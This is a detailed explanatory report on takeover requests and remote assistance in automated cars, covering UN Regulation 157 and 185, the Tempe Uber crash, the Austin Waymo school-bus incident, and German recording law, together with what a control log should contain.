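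### The takeover sequence in UN Regulation No. 157

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping sets a fixed order of events for a transition demand, its term for a takeover request.

| Time after the demand begins | What the car does |
|---|---|
| At once | Gives a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and suspends films and other distractions on its own screens |
| By 4 s | Intensifies the warning and adds vibration, unless the car is standing still |
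| 10 s at the earliest | Begins a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| During the manoeuvre | Turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s² |

The car must wait at least 10 seconds before it starts a manoeuvre, except after a severe failure, when it may start immediately. The driver can still take over after the 10 seconds, while the manoeuvre is under way. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation permits, a car that keeps its speed covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds and another 163 metres while stopping at 4 m/s². The wait and the stop together take about 19 seconds.

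If an event is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the system must issue the demand early enough to stop the car before that point even if nobody responds. If the event is unexpected, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event, however close it is. At the Tempe car's speed, a car travels 200 metres in 10 seconds, so one that only waited for its driver could reach an object long before the manoeuvre began.

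The regulation therefore does not make avoiding a collision depend on the driver's answer. The system may slow down during the demand, or stop if the situation requires it, for instance because an obstacle blocks the path. When a collision is imminent, it must brake, with full force if necessary, or steer away. Uber's software, by contrast, withheld braking for a second in an emergency.

The rules require more than a button press to show that the driver has taken over. The driver can end automated driving by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel in response to the demand to take over also counts, but only if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that their eyes are on the road or the mirrors. A dedicated off switch must be protected against accidental use and work only when the driver has control of the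 steering.

The car also has to check beforehand that someone could respond. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it has not, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. It also issues a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

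These figures come from the version in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four later supplements, and its summaries mention no change to the timing. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted a separate regulation that covers automated driving more widely, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) gives the new regulation's number as 185 and reports that its drafters amended the fallback requirements before adoption. The timings in Regulation 157 may therefore not apply to cars approved under Regulation 185.

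### The Tempe crash with a request: a calculation

The NTSB's timeline can be used to estimate roughly whether a request would have helped in Tempe. The arithmetic below is not a finding by the investigators.

When Uber's software first labelled the object "other", the car was about 100 metres from the point of impact and travelling at about 20 m/s. Suppose it had asked the operator at that moment what the object was, kept its speed and braked only after the answer. With distance D, speed v and braking a, the time available for an answer is

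t = (D − v² / 2a) / v

At Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s², stopping takes about 29 metres, which leaves about 3.6 seconds before braking must start. If the braking also builds up at Uber's limit of 5 m/s³, stopping takes 42 metres and leaves 2.9 seconds.

If the answer had taken 3.97 seconds, the average for the list in CooperationCaptcha, the car could not have stopped in time. It would have been about 21 metres from the point of impact when the answer came, and would have reached that point at about 38 km/h if the brakes acted instantly, or 61 km/h if braking built up at Uber's rate.

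A takeover request would have given the operator slightly longer to respond, because a human could brake harder than Uber allowed its software to. At the 9 m/s² that Tempe police measured on that road, stopping takes 22 metres, which leaves 3.9 seconds to respond. If she had responded in three seconds, as she did to the disengagement alert earlier on the trip, 40 metres would have remained, enough to stop by braking at 5 m/s². But this time she would also have had to look up, find a figure in the dark and decide to brake hard.

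Now suppose the car had begun to slow at 2.5 m/s² as it asked, the gentle rate that the ORIAS design uses.

| | Keeps its speed while asking | Slows at 2.5 m/s² while asking |
|---|---|---|
| Speed after 3.97 s | 72 km/h | 36 km/h |
| Distance left | 21 m | 40 m |
| Distance needed to stop at 7 m/s² | 29 m | 7 m |
| If nobody answers | Reaches the point of impact at 72 km/h | Stops after 80 m |

With Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, the gentle stop takes 85 metres instead of 80, which is still short of the point of impact. The car would have stopped in time even if the human hadn't answered. The human's main contribution would be to tell the car when it can safely speed up again.

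The result depends on when the slowing starts. ORIAS, designed for 50 km/h, waits 4.4 seconds before it slows, and in that time the Tempe car would have covered 88 of the 100 metres. If the car had instead started to slow after three label changes within two seconds, it would have done so about 76 metres before the point of impact. It would have reached that point at about 16 km/h, some 2.4 seconds later than it did. In those extra seconds, a person walking at an ordinary pace would have moved more than 3 metres further.

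The car would also slow down for every harmless object that the software can't distinguish from a dangerous one. If the human answers "harmless" after four seconds and the car then accelerates at 1.5 m/s², it loses a little under 3 seconds of travel time. At the 11 triggers an hour in the earlier example, that adds up to about half a minute per hour. The effect on drivers behind matters more than the delay, because they would see the car halve its speed on an apparently clear road 11 times an hour. Slowing for every object labelled "other" could be far worse, since the label might cover anything from a bin to a bush, and it is unknown how often Uber's software used it on ordinary trips.

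A designer can reduce slowdowns by having the car ignore objects that could not reach its path in time. This filter has to allow for unknown objects that are moving or might start to move. Herzberg was still outside the car's lane when the system first labeled her "other". A rule that reacted only to unknown objects directly ahead, as Uber's did, would have ignored her at the only moment when gentle braking was enough to stop the car.

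## Asking a remote human: the Waymo school bus case in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a human in another state about whether the bus had its signals on. The human gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus. A human in Tempe would have had about four seconds to answer a question about the object ahead, but the Austin car was already standing still, so the failure had little to do with how fast people can respond.

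### What triggers a question, and what the agent sees

A driverless taxi has no driver to ask, so its software contacts a remote assistant, or "agent". Much of the public information about this work comes from letters that seven American companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, after he asked how they use remote assistants. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, compared its agents to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. If no agent responds, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

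In its letter, Waymo says its software asks for help in ambiguous situations where more context may be useful, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". Waymo's agents wait in a pool rather than watching particular cars for signs of trouble, and the system sends each request to someone certified for that kind of question. The questions range in complexity from whether a car is clean to how to get around an obstacle.

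According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent can view and rewind live video from the car's exterior cameras, and can see a three-dimensional drawing of what the software has detected. Most exchanges are a question and an answer. At roadworks with oddly arranged cones, for example, the car may send a question about which lane they close. The agent can also request a certain lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.

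The software keeps driving while it waits, and it can reject the advice. In one example from Waymo's letter, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo says the software usually resolves the uncertainty before the agent replies and does not rely on agents to avoid collisions.

### What seven companies told the Senate inquiry

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the replies and includes some figures from later correspondence. The delays below are one-way signal times and exclude the time the agent needs to look and decide.

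| Company | Where the agents work | One-way delay | Whether an agent can move the car directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Can prompt a stopped car forward at about 3 km/h; used only in training |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given | Yes, at up to 16 km/h, as a last resort |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | No |
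| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given | No |

Markey's office regards Waymo's longer delay from abroad as a safety risk. A car at 50 km/h covers about 2 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.5 metres in 250, which could matter a great deal to someone steering remotely. When an agent answers a question instead, looking and deciding take longer than the transmission. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the same car covers 69 metres in 5 seconds.

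Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. That is enough only if few cars ask at once. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, quotes Waymo's account of a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask an agent to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut, and the surge in requests caused a backlog and delayed some replies. If, hypothetically, 300 cars asked at the same moment and each answer took 20 seconds, 70 agents would reach the last car after 80 seconds.

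None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars request help. Motional came closest, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent, but it did not give the total number of interactions. Without that total, nobody outside the companies can work out how often agents answer wrongly.

Every company assured Markey that its software would not act on dangerous advice. But Phil Koopman, a researcher who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, calls the agents drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. The Austin incident supports part of his view, since the car set off after one word from an agent.

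### The bus on East Oltorf Street

The main source here is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that the agency may still revise. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side. The street has two lanes each way with no divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The Waymo car had no passengers.

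1. The Waymo, heading east in the left through lane, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another passenger vehicle passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

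Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding in its headline. The NTSB has established that the agent's answer was wrong but has not yet determined the probable cause. Waymo told the Austin station KXAN, which School Bus Fleet quotes, that it was cooperating with the NTSB. It was also running tests with the school district to understand the lighting patterns of stop arms.

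The NTSB does not say whether the agent watched live video or looked at a still picture, whether the bus's lights and arms were visible on the screen, or whether the agent rewound the recording. The three vehicles in the near westbound lane drove between the Waymo and the bus and may have briefly blocked the view. The NTSB also gives no clock times for the question and answer, so the agent may have taken two seconds to reply or 20.

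Markey's office suggests two unlikely explanations: the agent may have lacked a US driving licence, or may have seen outdated pictures because of a slow connection. The agent worked in Michigan, and the staff whom Waymo lets work on a foreign licence are in the Philippines. A delay of 150 milliseconds would hardly matter, because the arms were out when the car stopped and still out when it left.

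Markey had also asked each company to list any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Waymo withheld its answer as confidential on 17 February, five weeks after the incident. The NTSB published the agent's reply two weeks later.

### Why a clear request still failed

As an identification request, the exchange met most of the conditions discussed so far. The software treated the signals as an open question while the car was in a safe position. It asked about a specific object, and investigators could later trace the answer to an agent at a known site. (The fields that such a record needs are a separate matter, as is who answers for a wrong reply.)

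However, the car asked in a single question whether the object was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" is the correct answer if either part is false, so the answer alone does not show which part the agent got wrong. An agent who could not see the signals might also have chosen "No" if the screen had no "I can't tell" option. Separate questions, such as "Is this a school bus?" and "Are its stop arms out?", would make an error easier to locate and might prompt the agent to look for the arms.

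Waymo also measures how correctly and how quickly its agents handle requests. Speed is useful when a car is blocking a junction but has almost no value when a car has stopped for children. Waymo withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake and requires retraining, which encourages care but cannot undo the mistake.

The software's ability to reject advice did not help either. Waymo describes it mainly as a check on proposed paths, which the car rejects if they are unsafe at that moment. If the way past the bus was clear, the path would have passed this check. The danger was that children might step out, which is why the law requires drivers to wait even when the road is empty. Once the software accepted that the signals were off, it no longer had that reason to wait. Waymo has not publicly explained why its car accepted the answer, so this is an inference, but it suggests that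 a wrong fact can be harder for a car to reject than a wrong path.

### What might have kept the car in place

The value of a "No" depends on what the car already believed. Let p be the car's own estimate that the signals are on and e the chance that an agent answers wrongly. After a "No", the probability that they are on is

P(on | "No") = p × e / (p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e))

| Car's estimate before asking | After a "No", if agents err 12.5% of the time | After a "No", if agents err 1% of the time |
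|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1% |
| 90% | 56% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 93% | 50% |

The higher error rate comes from CooperationCaptcha, where people labelled mostly traffic signs, and the lower one is invented. Neither the car's estimate in Austin nor the error rate of Waymo's agents is public. If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting a little longer, the car should move only when the probability that the bus is loading is below 0.1 per cent, and no entry in the table is that low.

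Suppose the car estimates a 90 per cent probability that the bus's signals are on, and two remote agents both answer "No". If each agent errs 12.5 per cent of the time, the probability falls to about 16 per cent. If each errs 1 per cent of the time, it falls to 0.09 per cent, just below the limit. Both results assume that the agents' errors are independent, but two people looking at the same obscured picture would probably make the same mistake. A different kind of evidence would be more useful. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Waymo could have used the position data in online bus-tracking apps to avoid school buses. The same data could show that a large yellow vehicle standing at the kerb at 7:55 a.m. is a school bus on its route, but not whether its lights are on.

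**A clearer view** would have helped only if the agent could not see the signals. A few seconds of video would show a flashing light that a still picture can miss, as with the traffic lights in CooperationCaptcha. An extended stop arm is visible in a single picture unless something blocks it. If the arms were plainly visible and the agent overlooked them or misread the question, a sharper image would have changed little.

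**A rule could protect the cautious default**, so that a single "No" from the agent could not release a car that has stopped for a possible school bus. The car would wait until its cameras showed the bus's arms folded and its lights off, or until the agent had marked the folded arms in the picture. Of the three safeguards, only this one would have worked whatever was on the agent's screen, provided the car's cameras could see the arms. Kuribayashi and colleagues' design, in which a human can cancel a slowdown, would need the same protection.

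Under this rule, a car that misreads a bus parked with its signals off could be held up, along with the traffic behind it. The car could limit the delay by asking the remote human again after a minute. In most cases the bus would have left by then, and the car would no longer need an answer.

### The December 2025 recall concerned a different fault

By January, Waymo had recalled its software over school buses. It explained the fault in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)'s *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to get out of its way.

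Waymo released a software fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. The recall report does not mention remote agents. In those cases the software left a safe position on its own, whereas on 12 January the car set off after a human answered its question. The new software may have been working as Waymo intended, since a rule to stay stopped for active signals has no effect once the system treats the signals as off.

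The fault does not explain every earlier incident either. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May, which was before the August release. In the incident that led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025, a car drove around the front of a bus while students were getting off. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports Waymo's reply that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. In a case like that, the software might detect nothing that would trigger a request for human help.

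The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents by early December. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the district's letter about one of them, in which a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined, saying it believed its software fixes were sufficient.

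### Incidents after the fix, and the 2026 recall query

When the NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them after the November update. The NTSB identifies one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It has described a remote agent's part only in the East Oltorf Street incident of 12 January, so there is no published basis for blaming agents for the other violations.

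Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, replied that there had been no collisions and that the company was confident its cars behaved better around school buses than human drivers. He said human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than theirs. The raw count is not enough to compare the two, because human drivers also meet far more school buses, and neither man gives a rate that others could check.

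On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the fault. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will examine the fix and the causes of the later incidents. The causes matter here because a wrong answer from an agent and a wrong calculation by the software need different remedies.

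Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". The lack of citations is encouraging, but part of that period fell in the school summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone records it. Koopman notes that most of the reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras.

In September 2026, the NTSB's page on the case still had only the preliminary report. CBS News reported that the investigation would likely take 12 to 14 months, so the final report, which may describe the agent's screen, would come out in early 2027.

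## What a record of the transfer must contain, and what the law requires

The NTSB quoted the question the car sent in Austin and the agent's one-word answer, so someone must have stored the exchange. But without the message times and the image on the agent's screen, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the agent overlooked the stop arms or never had a clear view of them.

### What an investigator needs to know

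To reconstruct a request, an investigator must establish who was driving, what the software was uncertain about, what question it sent, what the human saw and did, and when control changed. If the human only identified an object, the investigator must also establish how the car used the answer. The entries in the right-hand column are invented.

| Question | Fields that answer it | Example |
|---|---|---|
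| Who was driving? | Driver or system, software version, start time | ADS, version 4.2, since 21:39:02 |
| What did the software doubt? | Object number, position, competing labels with their probabilities | Object 318, 100 m ahead, left of the lane: bicycle 45%, pedestrian 40% |
| What did it ask? | Wording, answer options, type of signal, time sent | "What is this?", four options, beep, 21:58:10.40 |
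| What did the human see? | The picture or video as displayed, and when it appeared | Live front camera, from 21:58:10.55 |
| What did the human do? | Answer or control input, who gave it, time | Driver touched "pedestrian", 21:58:14.40 |
| What did the car do with the answer? | Accepted or rejected, and the resulting action | Accepted, braking from 21:58:14.50 |
| When did control change? | Time of each input and of the system's switch-off | No change |

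A request and its answer need a shared number, because a car may send two requests within a few seconds and an investigator could otherwise match an answer to the wrong request. The log should also record when nobody answers. Consecutive entry numbers help prove that the system made no request. If entries 41 and 42 are both present, the system logged nothing between them, while a gap in the numbers means an entry is missing.

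### The control log under UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 requires a control log in every car with an approved automated lane keeping system. It took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* (2020). In the version of January 2023, UNECE, the UN commission responsible for these regulations, lists the events that the log must include:

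- each activation of the system;
- each deactivation, with the control the driver used;
- each transition demand, with one of eight reasons;
- the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre;
- severe failures, detected collisions and any reduction or blocking of the driver's input by the car.

The list also includes some lane-change events. Each entry consists of the event, its reason, the date and the time, and an investigator must be able to identify the software version that was running. Entries do not have to include the car's position, its speed or any information about objects on the road.

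The eight reasons for a transition demand are a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver, an absent or unbuckled driver, a system failure, and the driver's use of the brake, accelerator or indicator. A takeover request about an uncertain object would count as an unplanned event, under the same code as a sudden snowstorm. An identification request would leave no entry, because the system keeps driving and issues no transition demand. Makers may store more than the regulation requires.

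The log is also incomplete about how a driver takes over. The listed reasons for deactivation are the off switch, steering, accelerating and braking. An attentive driver may also respond to a transition demand just by taking hold of the wheel, but this has no code of its own. The log also doesn't have to include the gaze or head movement the system used to judge that the driver was attentive. An investigator could learn that the system switched off but not be able to check whether the driver was looking at the road.

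Logged times are in whole seconds and may be wrong by up to one second. If the errors in the start and end times are independent, a 3-second takeover could appear in the log as lasting anywhere from 1 to 5 seconds. Most differences that researchers measure between groups of drivers are smaller than this error. When several events share a time stamp, the log must at least show their order.

The regulation sets no minimum capacity for the log, but the manufacturer must document the capacity it provides. According to a footnote, the UN working party was considering 2,500 time stamps, to correspond to six months of use, or about 14 a day. That is ample if requests are rare, but at the 11 requests an hour in the earlier example, each followed by a takeover and a reactivation, the log would fill up after about 76 hours of automated driving.

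A driver can switch the system on only if the log is working, and the system must issue a transition demand if the log fails.

### How a control log differs from a crash recorder

Many cars also carry an event data recorder, which stores how the car moved and how its safety systems worked around the time of a crash. It keeps recent data in temporary memory and saves them when a crash or similar event triggers it. The UN rule on these recorders, reproduced on EUR-Lex, excludes the date, time, location and any information about the driver from the recorded data. A control log, by contrast, records throughout the trip whether the human or the automated system was driving.

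NTSB investigators found that the built-in modules of the Volvo that crashed in Tempe had stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact. These data covered the crash but not the operator's last handover, 19 minutes earlier.

Regulation 157 requires that an investigator who downloads the crash recorder's data also be able to retrieve the control log's entries from the 30 seconds before the trigger. If there are none, the investigator must at least be able to retrieve the last activation or deactivation since the car was switched on. National law may require this extract to omit dates and clock times, in which case each entry shows only how long before the trigger the event occurred.

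### Section 63a and section 1g of the German Road Traffic Act

Germany has separate recording rules for cars with a driver and for driverless vehicles. Both sets of rules are in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), the country's Road Traffic Act, as amended to May 2026.

Section 63a applies to cars with a driver. The car must store its position and the time, both from satellite navigation, whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system asks the driver to take over, or a technical fault occurs. The section doesn't require the car to store the reason for the request.

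Authorities that prosecute traffic offences may obtain these data on request, but only as much as they need for the case. After an accident involving the car, its keeper must arrange for anyone else who needs the data to make or defend a legal claim to receive them. Accident researchers may receive anonymised data. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

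Section 63b of the Act leaves it to a ministerial regulation to specify who must ensure that the car stores the data, the type and location of the storage, and how the data is protected when the owner sells the car. In 2019, the German motoring club ADAC complained in *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen* that the rules did not yet settle where the data would be stored or how people entitled to it would get access.

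Section 1g covers driverless vehicles, which have a "technical supervisor" who can approve manoeuvres or switch the system off. The keeper must store 13 kinds of data, including position, speed, software status, weather, network delay and any commands or information sent to the vehicle from outside. The duty applies when the supervisor intervenes, in accidents and near misses, after an unplanned lane change or swerve, and when operations are disrupted. The German vehicle authority can demand these data and the supervisor's name and proof of qualifications.

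| What a full record would show | UN Regulation 157 | Section 63a | Section 1g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A takeover request | Yes, with a broad reason | Yes, without a reason | No driver to ask |
| The object and the software's doubt | No | No | Not listed |
| The wording of a question | No | No | Not listed |
| What the human saw | No | No | Not listed |
| The human's answer | Only if it switches the system off | Only if control changes | Yes, as information sent to the vehicle |
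| Position | No | Yes | Yes |

If the Austin incident had happened in Germany, the agent's "No" would have been information sent to the vehicle, and the keeper would have had to store it if answering counted as an intervention. The network data would have shown whether a slow connection delayed the picture. The list does not expressly include the car's question or the picture on the agent's screen, which the car sent to the agent.

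### The rules adopted in 2026

UN Regulation No. 185, adopted in June 2026, covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These vehicles must carry a control log that keeps safety-relevant data available for oversight, according to UN News (2026).

The new log includes more than changes of control. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the UN guidance behind it in *DSSAD guidance document*, and says the drafters moved this guidance into Annex 8 of the regulation. The guidance calls for time-stamped records of events such as activation, fallback responses and departures from the permitted conditions. It also calls for continuous data on the vehicle's motion and its sensors around a trigger such as a collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April correction to the draft that makes camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds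 after.

During drafting in February 2026, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK also proposed changes concerning "detected objects" and the precision of the data, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). Even a stored list of objects might not show how sure the software was of each label or what it asked a human about each object.

Seven seconds of images would have covered the Tempe crash from the moment the car first detected Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, but they could miss the start of a slower failure. If a Level 3 car asked its driver to take over because of an uncertain object and hit that object 12 seconds later, the images would begin 5 seconds after the request. The log would include the time of the request, but the images would not show the object when the software first classified it as uncertain. In Austin there was no collision, so a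 log that saved sensor data only around collisions would have saved none.

The log's official purpose helps to explain these limits. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party agreed that the log was mainly for monitoring safety and identifying when the system was in control, though its data could also help to settle liability. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), which the UK government commissioned, comes closer to what an investigator needs. It recommends that the log show, among other facts, whether the car issued a takeover request.

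*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), by CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, warns that storing non-essential data would raise cloud costs and complicate vehicle design. This concern applies more to video than to text. Suppose a car makes 11 requests an hour, drives itself for an hour a day and stores each request as 1 kilobyte of text and 10 seconds of video at 2 megabits per second. After six months it would have about 2 megabytes of text and 5 gigabytes of video. A cheap memory card can hold both, but uploading the video from a million such cars would require 5 petabytes of storage. A car could keep the video on board and upload it only after an incident.

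Older cars remain under older rules. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 and the crash recorder regulation among those due for amendment in June 2026, so details of the 2023 text may have changed. Sweden had asked whether Regulation 157 would adopt the newer logging rules. In the EU, Regulation 157 covers automated cars that are not fully automated, according to the preamble to the fully automated vehicle rule on EUR-Lex. Britain also approves lane-keeping cars under Regulation 157, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

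China has a mandatory standard for control logs, GB 44497-2024, which took effect in January 2026. Both China and the United States endorsed the new UN rules, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. The UN also adopted a parallel text for countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs identifies this text as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The regulation binds makers only after a country writes it into its own law. American engineers also have a voluntary guide, SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), which defines a minimum set of data for crash analysis because the automated system may be the only source of evidence.

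### The Tempe and Austin records side by side

Uber's test car stored far more data than Regulation 157 would require. The data include a complete handover from earlier in the trip, which can be compared with the last seconds before the crash and with the published facts about Austin.

| | Tempe, 19 minutes before the crash | Tempe, last 5.6 seconds | Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was driving | ADS, then the operator for 10 s, then ADS | ADS until 0.02 s before impact | ADS |
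| What the software doubted | Reason for disengaging not published | Labels and predicted paths known; probabilities not published | Whether it faced a school bus with active signals; probabilities not public |
| What it asked | Alert that the system was disengaging, 19 min 25 s before impact | No request about the object; an alert at 0.2 s | Exact wording known; time not public |
| What the human was shown | Tablet display, stored as video | Tablet display, with nothing that needed input | Not public |
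| What the human did | Took control after 3 s and tagged the event on the tablet | Looked up at about 1 s, steered at 0.02 s | Answered "No"; time not public |
| What the car did next | Stayed under manual control until the operator re-engaged the system | Began a plan to slow gradually | Drove past the bus; why it accepted the answer is not public |
| When control changed | To the operator at 19 min 22 s, back to the ADS at 19 min 12 s | 0.02 s before impact | Never |

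The Tempe data are strong evidence that the system did not ask the operator about the object. Uber gave the NTSB a video of everything the tablet displayed and every action the operator took on it, so investigators could check this for the whole trip.

The earlier handover shows that the alert worked and that the operator could respond within 3 seconds, but it is poor evidence that she was attentive for the rest of the trip. A log of the handover alone would have made her look like a reliable supervisor, but the cabin camera showed her looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving.

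The regulation did not exist in 2018 and would not have covered that road, but its format can be applied to the same events. A log in that format would show a transition demand, a deactivation and an activation about 19 minutes before the crash, then a deactivation by steering and a collision. It would not show the label changes or the second in which the software withheld braking. The steering entry might also mislead readers, because a log accurate to one second could not show whether the human had been in control for a full second before the impact or for 0.02 seconds.

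A log in that format would have no entry for the Austin incident, because the system was already active when the car reached the bus and stayed active, it issued no transition demand, and there was no collision. To reconstruct the incident, investigators would need the messages between the car and the agent, which the NTSB has so far published only in part.

### Clocks that disagree

In the Tempe crash, the system began its plan to slow down 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator turned the wheel 0.18 seconds later. Although the data had a resolution of hundredths of a second, a slight communication delay meant the NTSB could not tell whether the car had started to carry out the plan before she took control. A log therefore needs the time when the brakes or steering acted as well as the time of the command.

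Remote assistance adds the problem of separate clocks in the car and at the agent's console. Suppose the console's clock is 0.8 seconds behind and each message takes 0.15 seconds to arrive. The car sends a question at 10.00 seconds by its own clock, and the console logs its arrival at 9.35, apparently before the car asked. If both devices store the times of sending and receiving, an investigator can correct this with a standard formula:

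offset = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

Here the car sends the question at t₁ and receives the answer at t₄, while the console receives the question at t₂ and sends the answer at t₃. If the agent takes 3 seconds to answer, the four times are 10.00, 9.35, 12.35 and 13.30, and the formula gives −0.80 seconds. The formula is exact only if messages take equally long in both directions. With Motional's delays of 300 milliseconds to the agent and 80 back, the result would be wrong by 0.11 seconds, which is small compared with the time a person needs to answer.

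### Data that only the company holds

In Tempe, the NTSB depended on Uber for the labels, the predicted paths and the tablet data. Investigators compared Uber's figures for the car's motion with those in Volvo's modules and found them consistent. They could not check the labels this way, because Volvo's modules did not record how Uber's software classified objects. The module for Volvo's own driver assistance system had recorded nothing about that system, which was off during the trip.

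The Austin bus had several external cameras, including some on its stop arms. Their footage can confirm what the vehicles did, but it cannot show the question or the agent's screen, so an investigator depends on Waymo's records for those.

A person seeking damages may find it harder to obtain the data than a public investigator would. US law bars courts from using any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil action for damages, so a claimant has to get the data another way. Under section 63a, a German claimant can require the car's keeper to arrange access.

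Regulation 157 makes investigators less dependent on the maker. It requires the log to be readable through the car's standard diagnostic socket, even without the main power supply, and makers must explain how to read it. The data in a passenger car must also survive an impact as severe as those in the UN's crash tests. However, the regulation leaves it to national law to decide who has a right to the data. *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022), from the carmakers' association OICA, points out that the regulation has no harmonised rules on availability, access and retrieval. Some countries also wanted the log to include location. An investigator may therefore be allowed to read the data in one country but not in another.

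### Overwriting and tampering

When a log under Regulation 157 is full, new entries replace the oldest. A severe crash usually stops the car, which protects the entries, but after an incident without a crash the car can keep driving and overwrite them. German law has a similar weakness, because section 63a extends the six-month limit only for accidents. The NTSB's investigation of the Waymo incidents is likely to take at least a year, so a log deleted after six months would be gone before such an investigation ended unless an authority had secured a copy.

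Regulation 157 also requires "adequate protection against manipulation", for example against erasure, but does not prescribe a method. One option is a hash chain. For each new entry, the software computes a short code from the entry and the previous code:

cᵢ = H(entryᵢ, cᵢ₋₁)

H is a function whose output changes unpredictably if any part of the input changes. If someone alters an old entry, its code and all later codes no longer match. A maker that controls the whole log could still recompute every code. If the car sent its latest code to an independent body once a day, that body could later detect such a change without receiving the driving data.

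A hash chain can reveal whether a log entry was changed after the software wrote it, but not whether the entry was accurate. If the software logs "no doubt" when its probabilities were close, the chain will preserve the false entry. If the sensor data are also stored, an investigator can run the software on them again and compare the results with the log.

### Cabin video and the agent's screen

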